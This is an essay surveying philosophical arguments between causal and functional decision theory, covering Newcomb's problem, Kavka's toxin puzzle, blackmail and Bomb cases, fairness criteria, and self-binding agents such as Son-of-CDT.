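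Arbital compares this agent to someone who pays $1 to throw a switch and another $1 to throw it back, which behavioural economists regard as a sign of irrationality. New information can change what a reasonable agent wants to do, but an agent whose values stay the same should not be able to predict that its preferences will reverse. The CDT agent does predict this, so it hires a man with a gun to hold it to its plan instead of trusting itself to follow through.

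The CDT agent pays twice only if the evening offer surprises it. An agent that expected the offer would know it was going to accept, and would look for an assistant it could not dismiss. So a far-sighted CDT agent pays only once. But it is still paying to overrule a later self that has exactly the same values. An FDT agent never has to do this, because it always acts as it would have bound itself to act. Yudkowsky and Soares count this in favour of FDT.

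The objection belongs to an older debate about whether a correct decision rule should recommend its own use, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms discussed in 1982. A decision theory is supposed to give advice about every choice, including how an agent that can rewrite itself should make decisions in future. If CDT advises such an agent to install a different decision rule, CDT seems to fail by its own standard. Causal theorists accept the premises of this argument but reject its conclusion.

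### Right to bind, and right to break free

*The Newcomb Problem* (Burgess 2004) divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gets the information for its forecast. A person should commit to one-boxing in the first stage, but two-boxing is rational in the second. On this view, the agent was right to hire the assistant and right to dismiss him, because what it could bring about had changed during the day, though its values had not.

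Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. He adds that when he taught the problem to undergraduates, the one-boxers argued that committing to one box makes the million likely, and many came to agree that the same reasoning supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. The argument is most convincing to someone who hears about the problem before the prediction, so part of the appeal of one-boxing may come from imagining oneself at that earlier stage.

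Burgess later compared Newcomb's problem to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a person $10,000 for intending to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention at midnight, and the money does not depend on whether the person then drinks. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, concludes that one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. But someone who knows they will have no reason to drink at noon may be unable to form the intention, and so may need something like the assistant.

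The philosopher Arif Ahmed has tried to show that a CDT agent can go wrong over time even without hiring anyone. In his case, Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are these:

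| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, then bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, then bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, then bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, then bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that is almost certain of the predictor's accuracy will bet that the prediction was right. Whether it has taken one box or both, it would have done $50 better by making the other choice and betting the other way, whatever the prediction was. The usual argument for two-boxing is that an agent should never choose an act when it knows that another act would leave it better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports the same principle for sequences of acts, which CDT violates.

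Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021) that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like somebody else's. When two people defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each knows that they would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. By the same reasoning, the morning agent and the evening agent are like two people who each do the best they can. Schwarz accepts that his preferred version of CDT leads the agent to choose one box and then bet that the prediction was right, and he does not think this is clearly a flaw.

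This answer is consistent, but it relies heavily on the comparison with two prisoners. The prisoners defect because they want different things, whereas the agent's earlier and later selves both want the agent to have as much money as possible. Schwarz himself finds it puzzling that the agent can fail to carry out the best combined plan even though its relevant beliefs and desires stay the same between the two choices. His explanation depends entirely on what the agent controls at each moment, which is what FDT's supporters dispute.

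### Rachel and Irene

The philosopher James Joyce gave the best-known defence of the two-boxer in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). He used a version of Newcomb's problem that Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, credits to Sobel. On a Monday, a rich psychologist offers a person $1,000. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 into the person's bank account if he expected them to refuse, and nothing otherwise. He has made this offer to 200 people and correctly predicted the choices of all but one.

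In Joyce's story, Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich. Rachel answers that the psychologist knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she was going to get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel says she does, since it would have made her rich, but that people of either type should still take the $1,000. In the passage Arbital reproduces, Joyce says Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice."

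Derek Parfit defended a more general form of this reply in *Reasons and Persons*, arguing that a theory of rationality can be true even if it tells us to become disposed to act against it. In one of his examples, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer move him and the robber gains nothing by making them. The man was rational to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. A causal theorist can likewise say that it was rational to create Son-of-CDT, even though it sometimes acts irrationally.

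Joyce has Rachel reason that nothing she can do now will alter her type. Supporters of FDT answer that she is poor only because she thinks this. Her type, they say, is just the sort of decision she makes in this situation, and she is making that decision now. Gary Drescher, cited on Arbital, argues that raising a hand today settles a fact about the universe a billion years ago, namely that its state then would lead to that hand going up. If people control whether they raise their hands, he sees no reason to deny that they control such facts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that a deterministic agent has only one physically possible act, just as its procedure has only one mathematically possible output, so any objection to its controlling the output applies equally to its controlling the act.

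They also argue that CDT agents sometimes choose badly from options that everyone has, which Rachel's defence doesn't cover. In Death in Damascus, a traveller learns that Death will come for her tomorrow. Death's appointment book lists where she will be, based on a perfect prediction. She values her life at $1,000,000, and can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Suppose someone offers to sell her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. If she lets it decide where she goes, she has an even chance of surviving. An FDT traveller buys the coin. A CDT traveller refuses it, although she fully believes that Death will otherwise find her wherever she goes. She holds Death's location fixed when she compares the two cities, so at least one of them always seems to offer an even chance already.

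This case seems more damaging to CDT than Newcomb's problem, since nobody made the CDT traveller a worse offer because of her type. It relies only on how she uses her own beliefs, not on self-endorsement.

### The agent one would build and the act one should do

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the opposite complaint, that FDT gives bad advice because it answers the wrong question. Suppose a man can keep a ruinous secret from becoming public by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but can make mistakes, and the man is certain he will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the man has already been blackmailed and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

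If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then by the same calculation as in Mechanical Blackmail, FDT recommends refusing only if a refuser would receive the threat by mistake less than one time in a million. But when that condition holds, an FDT agent who receives the threat accepts ruin rather than pay a dollar.

The philosopher Will MacAskill made the same complaint in 2019 with a case called Bomb. Someone alone in the universe must take one of two boxes. She knows that the left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Taking the right box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that she would take the right one. If it had predicted that she would take the left box, it would have put no bomb there. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT tells her to take the left box and burn to death, unless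 she thinks that such a death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

Before the prediction, a CDT agent with the same values would bind itself to take the left box. So in both examples the two theories agree about which disposition is best to have, and disagree only about what to do when it has turned out badly. Schwarz says that comparing agents over their whole lives, including the situations they get into, amounts to asking what an engineer should build. He thinks this is a reasonable question, but that the man facing the blackmailer has to decide whether to pay, and clearly does better by paying.

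Some supporters of FDT reply that one shouldn't imagine the man refusing while still being blackmailed, because if the predictor was right about him, a man who would refuse would never have received the threat. They add that it would be odd if the right choice changed abruptly as soon as the predictor had any chance of being wrong. This reply is persuasive when the predictor is perfect, but harder to accept when the predictor can err, because someone who sees the bomb and is set on taking the left box has excellent evidence that the predictor erred.

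Schwarz also doubts that an engineer would choose FDT. In his example Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing even if miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in the same position stays childless and has a much better life.

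An engineer could also get most of the benefits of FDT by changing what a CDT agent values. A CDT agent that is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay blackmail, so blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. A prisoner who cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own has no reason to confess. In Schwarz's version, each prisoner serves one year if both keep silent and five if both confess, and if only one confesses, she goes free while the other serves ten. The prisoner's silence cuts their combined sentence from ten years to two if the clone also keeps silent, and leaves it at ten if the clone confesses. Schwarz's engineered agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation almost never arises in a world like ours.

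This seems to explain well how evolution could have produced people who resist threats without following FDT. It is less helpful to the purely selfish agents in most of these examples. Schwarz grants that such agents might do better with FDT over a lifetime in our world, but he does not think this makes FDT's advice correct. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict on the $1 blackmail from premises the other accepts.

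### What makes a problem fair

Joyce's and Schwarz's replies suggest that CDT agents do badly because the world happens to reward something else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this can happen, as with Upsilon, who paid only agents that chose alphabetically. They therefore compare theories only on fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem itself. They count Newcomb's problem as fair and say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

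They admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet an FDT agent always receives it, while a CDT agent may escape. Intuitively, this game is unfair to FDT, and the proper comparison would be a game that punishes people for acting like a copy of a CDT agent. But nobody has a general method for translating a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. Procreation raises a similar difficulty, because the son's existence depends on what FDT recommended to his father, not on anything the son does.

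Arbital acknowledges that each theory has its own idea of fairness. For CDT, a problem is fair if the results depend only on the physical act, and on such problems CDT agents always do as well as anybody. FDT counts a wider class of problems as fair, including those in which others respond to how one would behave, but it excludes some that CDT considers fair. In one example, Omega would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if FDT in particular recommended picking up a certain $20 bill in the street. A CDT agent picks up the bill and thinks that the FDT agent who left it there could have had $20 too.

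The case for the wider class is that predictions are part of ordinary life. A CDT agent hoping for a lift out of the desert might say that the driver reads its face, which an ideal agent would control. But most people cannot do this perfectly, so what the driver sees is connected to how they later behave. Arbital asks why a theory of choice should ignore connections that exist. This is a good reason to want advice that covers such problems, but it does not refute Rachel. She can grant that the psychologist treats everyone by the same rule and still point out that whether the money was in her account was settled before he spoke to her.

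### Whether being unable to bind oneself is an excuse

A causal theorist could also blame the poor results on the agent's inability to commit. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a decision rule leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the rule. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) examines this principle.

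"Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" describes a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time. She will lose her place in Eden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other slices, taking one more can do no harm, so she takes them all and has to leave. If she could bind herself to stop after some large number, she could have nearly all the apple she wanted and stay. It seems reasonable to say that she needs a way to bind herself rather than a better decision rule.

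Meacham argues that the principle has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. Arbital's Termites Dilemma suggests one way it may excuse too much. An honest predictor writes to a landlord asking for $1,000, and truthfully says that either the building has termites, which would cost the landlord $1,000,000, or the predictor expects him to pay, but not both. A follower of evidential decision theory pays, because paying would be good news about the building, though it has no effect on whether there are termites. Most theorists count this against evidential decision theory. But before any letter came, the same landlord would have bound himself not to pay, since paying can only lose money overall. He pays only because he could not bind himself in time, so the principle would excuse his theory as well.

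The principle also protects CDT less than it may seem to. In Retro Blackmail, the agent has an effective way to bind itself and declines to use it. A defender would have to say that the agent could not bind itself early enough, which in this case means before anyone had written its code. If a theory is excused because its agent could not act before it existed, it is hard to see how any failure against a predictor could count against a theory.

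### What self-endorsement can establish

Arbital also objects that CDT needs two theories where FDT needs one. The first is CDT itself, which covers rational decisions. The second is more complicated and describes the agent that a rational agent would turn itself into, who treats predictions made after 7am differently. Arbital compares this to a rule of following the evidence on every subject except those on which Fred from accounting has an opinion, and believing Fred about those.

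The charge that wanting to be bound counts against CDT seems overstated. A CDT agent chooses its successor with the same formula it uses to choose between boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it needs no second theory. But the successor does not use that formula, and whether this is a defect depends on whether a correct decision theory must recommend that agents keep using it.

A decision theory can endorse itself and still be wrong. An agent that always picks the alphabetically first option, if asked to choose among Alphabetical, Causal and Logical Decision Theory, would pick Alphabetical, the theory it already follows. Arbital uses this example to concede that simplicity and coherence do not prove a theory right, and counts them in FDT's favour only because FDT agents also do well and need no false beliefs.

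Son-of-CDT is a more serious example because it is a capable agent and has no wish to replace itself. If the scan happens at 8am, a successor bound at 7am takes one box and a successor bound at noon takes both, and each fully endorses itself. The two differ only in when they were bound, but if the problem has a correct answer, at least one of them is wrong.

Perhaps endorsing itself is necessary for a theory to be correct, but not sufficient. This is more plausible, but no theory endorses itself in every possible world. Omicron's sledgehammer gives CDT agents a reason to give up CDT, and one could invent a similar attacker for any other theory. So the requirement has to be limited to fair problems. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT meets it, as far as they know. But CDT also endorses itself in every problem that is fair by CDT's standard, since CDT agents do as well as anyone in those problems.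 The test therefore rules out CDT only for people who already accept FDT's broader standard of fairness.

Designers of artificial agents have a more practical reason to care about stability. If they install CDT in a system that can rewrite itself, the system will soon be running a different decision procedure, which makes that procedure worth studying whatever one thinks about the true theory of rational choice. According to Arbital, people with a background in computer science developed the logical decision theories, and a program whose output conflicts with its own code looks badly wrong to them.

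### A causal argument for one-boxing

Some who accept CDT's picture of causes believe that it supports one-boxing. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, says that he had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, but that the complaint about predictors who reward irrationality had come to sound self-pitying to him. He treats the decision as a separate event from the act. In the toxin puzzle, a person who decides before midnight to drink causes both the scanner reading that earns the $10,000 and the drinking the next day. Since the money outweighs a few hours of sickness, deciding to drink is best, and the person then carries out that decision.

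Spohn thinks that if a person in Newcomb's problem has already decided to take one box when the predictor examines him, that decision causes both the prediction and the later act. All the causes run forward in time, and deciding to one-box has the higher expected value. Spohn still says that someone in the smoking lesion problem should smoke, because the common cause there is a lesion, not the decision.

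Most people first hear of the boxes when they are standing in front of them, and Spohn acknowledges that this is the weak point. He suggests that a rational person may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this by reflecting, just as most people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. This is possible, but it makes the advice hard to use. A person who finds he was not committed at the time of the forecast gets no reason from Spohn's diagram to take one box.

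Spohn and Burgess reach different verdicts, but both think it is worth being committed before the forecast, and both explain this by ordinary causation. They disagree about whether a committed person may reconsider when the boxes arrive. For Spohn, someone who is truly decided does not even entertain the thought of reconsidering, and so never asks what would be best at that point.

### A theory of commitment

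Another way to end the dispute is to say that decision theory is about which acts are rational, while FDT's supporters have been working on a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that it would be good to bind oneself before meeting a blackmailer who predicts people's choices. So, on this proposal, one should make a single general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. A person who has made this commitment will pay the driver after reaching town and take the left box in Bomb. She does so out of something like loyalty to her past self, and doesn't have to claim that either act is rational or changes the past.

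This makes FDT's advice much easier to understand, and it fits the two theories' agreement about which dispositions are worth having. But the general commitment is less obviously good than it sounds, because the commitment a CDT agent would actually make is Son-of-CDT, which leaves out predictions based on scans made before the commitment. Supporters of the proposal reply that hardly anyone has been predicting humans closely enough for this to matter to them. That is probably true of people today, but not of a program whose original code is on somebody's disk.

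An agent that is still undecided between CDT and FDT does not yet run either theory. It weighs arguments in a way that depends on its temperament and on whatever it heard last. If a predictor can work out what each theory recommends but cannot tell which one this agent will settle on, then what the predictor puts in the box does not depend on how the agent makes up its mind. The agent therefore has no incentive to become the kind of FDT agent that takes one box from this predictor. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, and even some supporters of FDT agree in this case. If the predictor can follow the agent's reasoning to its end, the contents of the box do depend on the result, and by FDT's standard the agent should then settle on taking one box.
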